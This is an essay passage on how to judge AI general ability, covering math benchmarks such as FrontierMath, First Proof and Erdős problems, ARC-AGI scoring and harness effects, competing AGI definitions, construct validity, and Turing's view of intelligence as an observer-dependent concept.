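OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice solved six of 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 13%, but not the same six each time. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a Google system. Epoch AI entered the problems itself so that Google's developers never saw them. By September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 90.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, equivalent to 40 correct answers out of 41. Astra also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, although a public page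 about it had suggested that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

FrontierMath is among the most careful tests of this kind, but its scores can still mislead because OpenAI paid for it and has seen much of it. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts the controversy over an early result from OpenAI's o3 model, when it emerged that the company had access to nearly all the problems and solutions existing at the time. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of that tier's 48 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20.

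The held-back problems allow a rough test for cheating. Over its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had seen (11%). If OpenAI had trained on the problems it held, we would expect a higher success rate on those, so the result is reassuring, though the numbers are small.

Errors in the problems were a bigger concern. In June 2026, after OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected, Epoch AI published a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. The grading program only compares a model's answer with the one on file, so if the one on file is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong. Because of the revision, Google's score of 48% in May and Astra's 97.6% in September also come from different versions of the test.

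The scoring also doesn't measure how a model reached its answer. When Tier 4 appeared, AI had solved three of its problems by relying on correct assumptions that it hadn't properly justified, so a referee would have sent the solutions back. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, noted that earlier systems tended to look for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

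Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding from the Tier 4 scores that AI can now solve the typical well-defined research problem, in any branch of mathematics, 90% of the time. FrontierMath's problem writers start from results they have already worked out and make sure each problem has a numerical answer, whereas most research problems have no known answer and require a proof.

### Secret lemmas and open problems

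First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, came closer to ordinary research. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) describes its first round. The mathematicians took ten lemmas, small theorems that serve as steps in a larger proof, from papers they hadn't yet put online. They posted the questions with encrypted solutions and released the key a week later. Public chatbots had solved two of the ten. OpenAI solved five and Google six, but neither company revealed how much its own mathematicians had helped.

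The organisers ran the second round themselves, on four AI systems. Thirty experts refereed the submissions without knowing their source, and at least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Refereeing on this scale takes so much work that the organisers can't easily repeat it for every new model.

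*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues for testing AI on open problems because success on them directly measures whether AI can advance a field. AI had several such successes in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about unit distances that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier, with methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem didn't usually use.

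In July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. A simple one in two dimensions, with the determinant of its matrix of derivatives, is

$$F(x,y) = (x,\; y + x^2), \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2x & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, $(x,\, y - x^2)$ undoes $(x,\, y + x^2)$. To confirm a counterexample, we only have to compute the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place, since no map could then undo it. A student with algebra software can do this in minutes without trusting Anthropic. The two-dimensional case is still open.

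On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), with results on problems from coding theory to quantum complexity. Yang-Hui He's list of the summer's results also includes a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which settles a question about eighty years old. The list includes the Navier–Stokes problem as well, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and has a million-dollar prize.

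Announcements like these show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often it does. Tao complains that companies publish their successes but not their failures. He adds that they seldom disclose how many attempts they made, what they spent, how much people helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

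Their benchmark is meant to fix this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose its 68 problems from the 652 still open. He had previously criticised the use of Erdős's problems as a benchmark, because they vary hugely in difficulty and many that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For this set he picked problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

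GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five and cost over $220,000 in all. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved another in only one of three, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy measure. Still, the same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% here within about two weeks. Both were hard mathematics tests with automatic checking, and anyone who saw only one score would have badly misjudged what the model could do with an open problem.

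On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results from an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and reported progress on 372. It counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

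The release addressed some of Tao's complaints. It gave the number of problems attempted, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which leaves little room for human guidance during the work. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

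Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, a quarter of the list, by 29 October, many of them through this release. At the start of September, the best model had scored 3%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 17 include every success by anyone at any cost, but they suggest that the list won't stay hard for long.

As solutions appear, they will enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to remove any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare models on the rest. This guards against testing models on solutions they have already seen, as GSM1k once did, but the list gets shorter with each removal.

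### Choosing what to ask

In all these tests, the system has to determine whether a given statement is true. Research also involves choosing which statements are worth investigating, and a machine that excels at the tests could still be very bad at that.

Tao develops this objection. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to build theories, understand the world and train their successors. Solving problems used to be a fair proxy for the rest, because someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique that others learned and applied elsewhere. A system optimised for solutions can solve problems without serving the other goals. It might, for example, produce a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. If so, a solved problem is weaker evidence about a machine than it was about a mathematician.

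In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this ability, judging which problems are interesting. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about each of ten contest problems for at least a minute, then rate its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. They excluded anyone who rated "What is 28 + 13?" above 90 for interest. Twelve language models rated the same problems many times.

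The models' average ratings were close to people's. The researchers measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 0 when one set of ratings does not help predict the other and 1 when it predicts the other perfectly. $R^2$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between people and models, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. So the best model predicted the human average about as well as other people did.

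Beyond the averages, the agreement was much weaker. An individual person's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.47. For the reasoning models, $R^2$ was 0.9 or more, so they nearly always rated interesting problems as hard too. Most models also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. Turning one half of the human ratings into the other would require moving each rating by 9.5 points on average, while turning GPT-5's ratings into the human ones would require moving each by 21.2.

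Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model, came closest to the human spread, at 12.4. A weak model's answers can vary randomly a lot from one run to the next, and this can look like a range of opinions, so the result may not mean that Mistral 7B has better taste.

The models also wrote their own contest problems. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, people rated the rest about 60 on average, whichever model had written them. But no model was good at predicting which of these problems people would like, so writing problems and choosing among them seem to be separate skills here. However, the study used models that are now old, and enjoying a contest problem is very different from knowing which conjecture is worth five years of work.

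Yang-Hui He offers a more demanding standard, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. In the early 1960s, Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer plotted data by computer and arrived at a conjecture that is still one of the most famous in mathematics. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering. The conjecture must be concrete enough to state, and mathematicians must find it hard and interesting enough to work on. He knew of no major conjecture that had passed as of November 2026.

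Two results have come close to passing the test. DeepMind researchers used AI to find new relations between properties of knots, but they could prove the result themselves, so it wasn't hard enough. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues found a pattern in data about elliptic curves that looks like a flock of starlings when plotted. Number theorists are still working on it, but people had guided the search. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of problems posed by other people but had yet to pose a comparable one of their own. The test is slow by design, though, because mathematicians need time to take an interest, and a conjecture from this October could hardly have passed by November.

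*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI and human texts on the same problems, using six research practices that connect a solution to later work. This method depends less on anyone's sense of what is interesting, but it is far less mechanical than checking a proof in Lean.

Defenders of formal tests can accept that choosing good questions is a real ability. They leave it out because nobody knows how to mark it without relying on taste. Taste also enters their own tests when people select the problems. Bloom calls his selection very personal and expects that any other expert would have made a different list. But once the list exists, his preferences don't affect whether a proof passes.

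### What formal tests leave open

Judging AI by formal tasks doesn't require assuming that a failure shows inability. A model that fails on one of Bloom's problems may have found the right argument but run out of money while formalising it. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Judging AI this way also doesn't involve treating one set of problems as a sample of all mathematics. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems, for example, concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his and of Erdős.

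It also doesn't cover abilities outside formal work. Someone can accept all these results, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November, and still be unsure whether the same systems are any better at running a business or comforting a child. AlphaGeometry 2, for example, solved its Olympiad problem in 19 seconds but could only do geometry.

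## The case for defining general ability before testing it

Two people can agree about everything AlphaGeometry 2 has done and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they mean different things by "intelligent". Another proof won't resolve that disagreement, however hard or unexpected it is. The third group wants a definition first because, without one, enthusiasts and sceptics can both wait until they see a result to decide whether it counts.

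The decathlon is an example of defining general ability before testing it. Nobody can say who the best all-round athlete is until someone picks the events and decides how many points a long jump is worth compared with a javelin throw. Officials settle both before the competition, so a marathon champion who comes last may object to the choice of events but can't dispute the result.

### How often benchmark designers say what they are measuring

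Bean and colleagues checked for such definitions in their review of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445.

Of the 445 articles, 78% defined what they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. So only about four benchmarks in ten tested something with a stated and widely accepted definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

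These counts involve some judgement too. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies and institutes release without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, starting with a precise definition of the ability being tested that states what the benchmark leaves out. If experts can't agree on a definition, it can still help to say what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer in a test of reasoning. Designers should then make sure that the benchmark measures this ability and little else, and choose questions that represent its whole range. They should also acknowledge the limits of any questions they reuse, check for contamination and use proper statistics. They should study the errors too, because a reasoning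 test that models fail mainly by putting their answers in the wrong format is largely a test of formatting. Finally, they should justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability they defined.

A definition also affects how much we can infer about a system's skills from a right answer. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing in which a question requires several skills together, and others in which any one of the skills is enough. Suppose half of all systems are good at algebra and half, independently, are good at picturing shapes. Leaving aside slips and lucky guesses, a system that solves a geometry problem requiring both skills must be able to picture shapes. If either skill is enough, solving the problem raises the probability that the system can picture shapes only from 50% to 67%.

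### What makes a test a test of reasoning?

Even with a clear definition, we need a way to tell whether a test measures what we defined. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from psychology of how to do this and applies the one he prefers to reasoning.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-takers and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. This may be a reasonable standard for people, but Freiesleben thinks it is too demanding for language models. Researchers who study the inside of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for reasoning as a whole. A strict defender of the causal account could conclude that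 we should stop talking about models' reasoning, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

The inferential account, which comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, requires evaluators to justify each conclusion they draw from a score. If a bank wants to use a reasoning score to choose a model for checking loan applications, it needs evidence that the score predicts how well a model checks them. The account avoids any claim about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben complains that it gives evaluators little help in working out what reasoning is.

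Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a way to do that in 1955. On their *nomological* account, a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of stated relations to other abilities and to things we can observe. Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives the term a definite meaning without requiring anyone to find reasoning inside a model. For his example, he takes the network from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities go together in people. He then describes four steps:

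1. Write down the network. Reasoning includes continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning. It should go together with working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and it should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. One question might ask what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Check that the questions represent the task, that models haven't seen them, and that scores agree with those from an independent benchmark for the same task.
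3. Combine these benchmarks into a reasoning score. Compute it for many models and check that it rises with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
4. Investigate any mismatch, then revise the benchmarks or the network.

The last step is the hardest. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies have found. The benchmarks may be faulty, CHC theory may not fit language models, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. This is sensible for now, but CHC is a theory of people, and a machine might well have a combination of abilities that no person has, which evaluators would miss if they always blamed the benchmarks.

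The ADeLe Team, researchers with a rival method, point out another problem with relying on correlations. Correlations reveal an ability only if the tested systems differ in it. If every model in a generation lacks long-term memory, memory can't explain why some score higher than others, so the analysis will miss it.

### General ability as efficient learning

Evaluators have proposed very different definitions of general ability, which are easier to compare using an imaginary system called Abacus. It has proved several open conjectures and writes clear English, but it can barely interpret a picture and can't interpret sound at all. It forgets everything at the end of a session, and it needs far more trial and error than a person does on new kinds of task.

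François Chollet, an AI researcher, would not be impressed by the conjectures alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, his formula is

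$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

A system does well if it masters tasks very different from those it has seen, with little prior knowledge and little practice. If two players become equally good at a new card game, one after three hands and the other after three million, they have the same skill but very different intelligence. Nobody can calculate the full formula exactly, because it uses the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that length.

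Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks put the idea into practice by giving every test-taker little information. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as how to count and recognise objects.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

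To measure efficiency, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions that a system takes to finish a level it has never seen. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25% and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Suppose Abacus finishes half the levels with five times as many actions as the baseline, and never finishes the rest. Each finished level is worth 4%, so if all levels count equally, its total is 2%.

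Chollet's formula counts everything a system learned in training as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during the test. A model that had practised on ten thousand similar games could therefore look like a very efficient learner.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

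OpenAI was puzzled that Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, since the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the software around the model. The score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels with these settings.

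ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The table shows the December results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) beside ARC Prize's September figures.

| Model | Date | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
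| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's 99.9% score, which goes a bit far. The harness gives the model no information about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as a human player does. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The standard score is still more useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms.

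The software can make an even bigger difference. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% when it ran inside NVIDIA's own agent system. Chollet's definition doesn't specify how much memory a system may use during a test, or whether to test the model alone or everything built around it. Evaluators still have to decide both, and their choices can affect the score more than which model they test.

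### General ability as a list of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and at least as skilled. They take ten abilities from CHC theory, adapt human tests to measure them, and weight each ability at 10%. A system that scored 100% would be an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

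The table shows GPT-5's points as *A Definition of AGI* reports them, beside a plausible set for Abacus.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-5 | Abacus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 1 |
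| Auditory processing | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **57** | **55** |

Abacus scores 2% on ARC-AGI-3 but 55% here, mostly because it knows a lot, reads and writes well, and works fast. Its proofs barely affect that score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, when even its Pro version failed most of FrontierMath's top tier, so a system that proves open conjectures can't score any higher in mathematics. This makes sense if the aim is to match well-educated adults, few of whom have proved a conjecture.

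A list like this helps expose weaknesses that impressive results can hide. GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories, for example, is more informative than its total. But the ten abilities are known in advance, so the score doesn't directly measure whether a system can cope with a kind of task nobody prepared it for.

### General ability as a profile that predicts success

The ADeLe method, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", begins by analysing what tasks require. The ADeLe Team defined 18 dimensions, including comprehension, attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. One dimension, volume, represents how long a task would take a person. A written scale for each dimension describes what a task at each level requires, and evaluators use these scales to rate every question in a benchmark. A sum about a baker's rolls would get a low rating for quantitative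 reasoning, while a research problem in number theory would get a high one.

They then give the questions to a model and plot, for each dimension, how often it succeeds at each level of demand. Success normally falls as demand rises, and the level at which it drops below, say, 50% can summarize the model's ability on that dimension. The 18 curves form the model's profile. To predict whether the model will succeed at a new question, they compare the question's demands with this profile.

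The team tested this on 15 language models and measured the results with AUROC, the probability that the method gave a better chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar kinds of task, and from 0.73 to 0.85, with an average of about 0.80, for kinds of task the method had not seen. The predictions were only slightly worse on unseen kinds of task, which is good evidence that the profiles capture something that extends beyond the original tasks. However, the models are old. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 were among the strongest, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

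The team used the same ratings to check the construct validity of 14 benchmarks, comparing the abilities each benchmark's designers claimed to measure with those it did measure. SciBench, a set of science problems, did best: of the five abilities on either list, two were on both (40%). Nine benchmarks had no overlap, including those drawn from the LSAT and SAT, two American admissions exams. A test can be useful for selecting students even if it measures the same abilities poorly in a machine.

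For Abacus, the curve for quantitative reasoning would stay high even on very demanding questions, while the curve for learning new concepts would fall early. The method would predict success on a hard calculation with familiar ideas, and failure on an easy one that depended on several unfamiliar rules. But the current version is for language models and has no dimension for seeing or hearing, so half of what is wrong with Abacus wouldn't appear. (The team says the method could extend to systems that process images or control robots.)

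No total would show whether Abacus has general ability, either. The team similarly answers the old question of whether AI can reason by saying that models can reason up to a certain level, which differs from model to model. This is less satisfying than a yes or no, but more useful to someone with a particular job for the system.

### When the definition becomes a target

One objection to defining general ability in advance is that developers will then train for the definition. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating. Researchers try many techniques on a popular benchmark and keep those that raise the score, so over time their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular.

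ARC-AGI-2 seems to be an example. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top score of 3% for the models of May 2025. According to Faisal, the best competition entry reached 24% later that year and 91.25% in 2026. A model trained from scratch with just 76 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It's hard to believe that a model this small has much general ability.

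*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much larger system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. For the puzzles, several agents write and test programs independently, and another component revises their answers. For the games, each agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the competition's hardware and gave it extra training. He attributes the scores to the combined effect of many such choices.

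Keeping a record of failed hypotheses would also be useful in a laboratory, so it is more than a trick for passing a test. Frieder did, however, design the system knowing what the test would be like. Under Chollet's formula, whatever the designer builds in counts as prior knowledge and should lower the system's measured intelligence, but leaderboard scores are not adjusted for it.

ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. Hidden tasks seem to catch some overfitting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found eight systems with scores on both the public and the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and all eight scored lower on the semi-private ones, by 5 to 38 percentage points, though those puzzles may also have been harder. But developers can still practise on games similar to the hidden ones.

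The foundation also replaces its tests as systems master them. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A new test can still serve the same definition, even if replacing the old one looks like changing the standard. A more serious problem is that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If designers look for tasks that current systems fail, the first scores will be low even for systems that can do nearly everything else. Those scores help find weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of how general a system is.

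Training for a definition is fine in itself. If developers trained a system until it could learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, they would have built what Chollet described. But they may train for the test instead, which is always narrower than the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues' list has the same problem, because developers know which ten abilities to work on. For example, Reynolds (2025) complains in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many models have no lasting memory and simulate it with huge context windows (the text they can consider at once) or by retrieving information from outside storage. Evaluators have to decide whether that counts as remembering.

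### Who chooses the events?

The other objection is that a definition only moves the disagreement to the choice of tasks and their weights. When athletics officials revised the decathlon's scoring tables in 1985, Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics became worth more than Jürgen Hingsen's world record, although the same times and distances had scored no better than Hingsen's under the old tables.

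Evaluators of AI have even more freedom. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with using a list of abilities that they can't change to suit themselves. But they still had to decide how to adapt human tests for machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the scores. They also left out parts of the human theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains, including smell and touch, that are in one standard version of the theory but not in theirs.

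*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half the weight to sensing and moving:

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average cognitive score} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

Each ability gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Abacus might get 1 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for language, 0.5 for fluid reasoning and 0 for visual reasoning, an average of 0.625. A 0 for sensing and moving brings its total down to about 31%, compared with 55% on the other scheme.

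The choice of average also affects the result. Reynolds points out that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, although it is doubtful whether anything that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the ordinary average, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the result zero whatever the other scores are, so both Abacus and GPT-5 would score nothing. The paper combines a range of averages, some harsher on weaknesses than others, and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

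The objection is convincing against any single number for general ability, but weaker against a profile, because readers can apply their own weights. A law firm may not care whether a system can recognise a tune, while a company that makes hearing aids might care a great deal. People who judge AI by surprise or by mathematics also weight some tasks more than others, but they don't have to write the weights down, which makes their judgements harder to dispute.

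The ADeLe Team also replies that, in its experience, the initial list of abilities matters little as long as evaluators check how well the resulting profiles predict what models will do. The team contrasts this with the OECD's scales, on which experts assign each model a level without deriving it from experimental results. If one list predicts success much better than another, that is a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on taste.

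This is a good reply, but evaluators still have to choose which tasks to check the predictions on. ADeLe's accuracy figures come from benchmark questions for language models. A list of abilities could predict those answers very well and still be little help in predicting whether Abacus could look after a toddler.

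## Whose expectations count?

In 1948, two years before he proposed the imitation game, Turing wrote a report on machine intelligence for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he argued that whether we call something's behaviour intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties. He added that we are hardly tempted to call something intelligent if we can explain and predict what it will do.

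Turing had tried this with chess. One person played against a human player and a "paper machine", another person who worked out each move from written rules with pencil and paper. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell them apart, and he wrote that playing a paper machine felt like a contest with something alive. The person working out those same moves from the rules presumably saw only tedious steps.

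*Impressiveness* is how much a performance raises observers' estimate of a system's ability, so it depends on the observers. Turing's remark suggests the stronger claim that intelligence also depends on them.

### Is intelligence like colour?

Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, argues that by an "emotional" concept Turing meant what philosophers now call a *response-dependent* one. The usual example is colour:

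> A thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

Defenders of this account think it would be a mistake to analyse redness in terms of light alone. A tomato reflects much the same light whether or not anyone is looking, but being red also involves looking a certain way to creatures like us. Proudfoot reads Turing as holding a similar view of intelligence, except that Turing offered only a sufficient condition. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it appears so to suitable observers in suitable conditions, but an intelligent machine might fail to appear so.

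If the observer's response is part of what we mean by intelligence, that would explain why the imitation game is scored by how often the interrogator guesses wrong. Otherwise, this is a very roundabout way to measure a machine, since the interrogator might just be gullible.

An observer can still be wrong about whether a machine is intelligent, just as a shopper under a yellow street lamp can be wrong about the colour of a tomato. Turing also thought that the answer depends partly on the machine's properties, and that it was absurd to decide by opinion poll whether machines can think. The philosopher Peter Millican, unlike Proudfoot, takes Turing to be warning us about prejudice. On that reading, we should guard against the observer's contribution.

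If Proudfoot is right, we need to know who counts as a suitable observer. This is fairly easy for colour, because most people sort tomatoes from limes in the same way all their lives. For machines, Turing wanted average people who weren't experts on computers. He also hid the contestants and made the interrogator compare a machine with a person, which helps against gullibility. But the average person's view of machines changes over time. Judges at early Loebner contests, which were based on Turing's test, disliked being fooled so much that they preferred to risk calling a person a machine. Suppose a chatbot would have fooled most interrogators in 1966 but would fool hardly any today. The observers of 1966 give us a reason to call it intelligent and today's observers don't, although its code is the same. We could settle this by choosing a year, but I can't see a reason to prefer one year over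 another.

Proudfoot may still be right about the word "intelligence". But whether a system can do something, such as multiply 23 by 47 correctly, doesn't depend on who is watching. Observers' expectations do affect their estimates of capability, because they see only a few performances and have to guess the rest. Unlike judgments based on Turing's "emotional" concept of intelligence, these guesses can be checked against what the systems go on to do.

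### Too little credit and too much

AI researchers have long complained about the *AI effect*, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute-force calculation. Reading print and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and are now ordinary features of office software. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Turing anticipated this in a 1952 broadcast, when he said that if we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard the result as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

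Sometimes the complaint is fair. A critic who said in 1970 that chess required real understanding, and in 1998 that it never had, should explain the change. But there may be a good explanation. Before Deep Blue, everyone who played chess at its level was a human with many other abilities, so nobody could tell how many of those abilities chess required.

Benson-Tilsen makes this point about language models in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He agrees that their impressive behaviour should raise our estimate of how generally intelligent they are, but he thinks people leave out a second update, that the behaviour needed less general intelligence than we had thought. Someone who makes only the first update will be too impressed by each new result, while making only the second leads to an extreme form of the AI effect, in which a machine could master every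 task on a list without raising that person's estimate of its intelligence.

The opposite mistake is the *ELIZA effect*, named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program asked whether he had. Many users treated it as though it understood them. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The effect can occur even in people who know how the program works.

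The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that users also influenced how capable ELIZA appeared. Some tried to trick it into talking nonsense, but many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. A conversation that the user has kept on track is poor evidence of what the program can do. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected to her father's story that the program took in his secretary. She suggests that the woman needed somewhere to put her feelings and was willing to use the program for that. If so, the secretary may not have misjudged the program's abilities.

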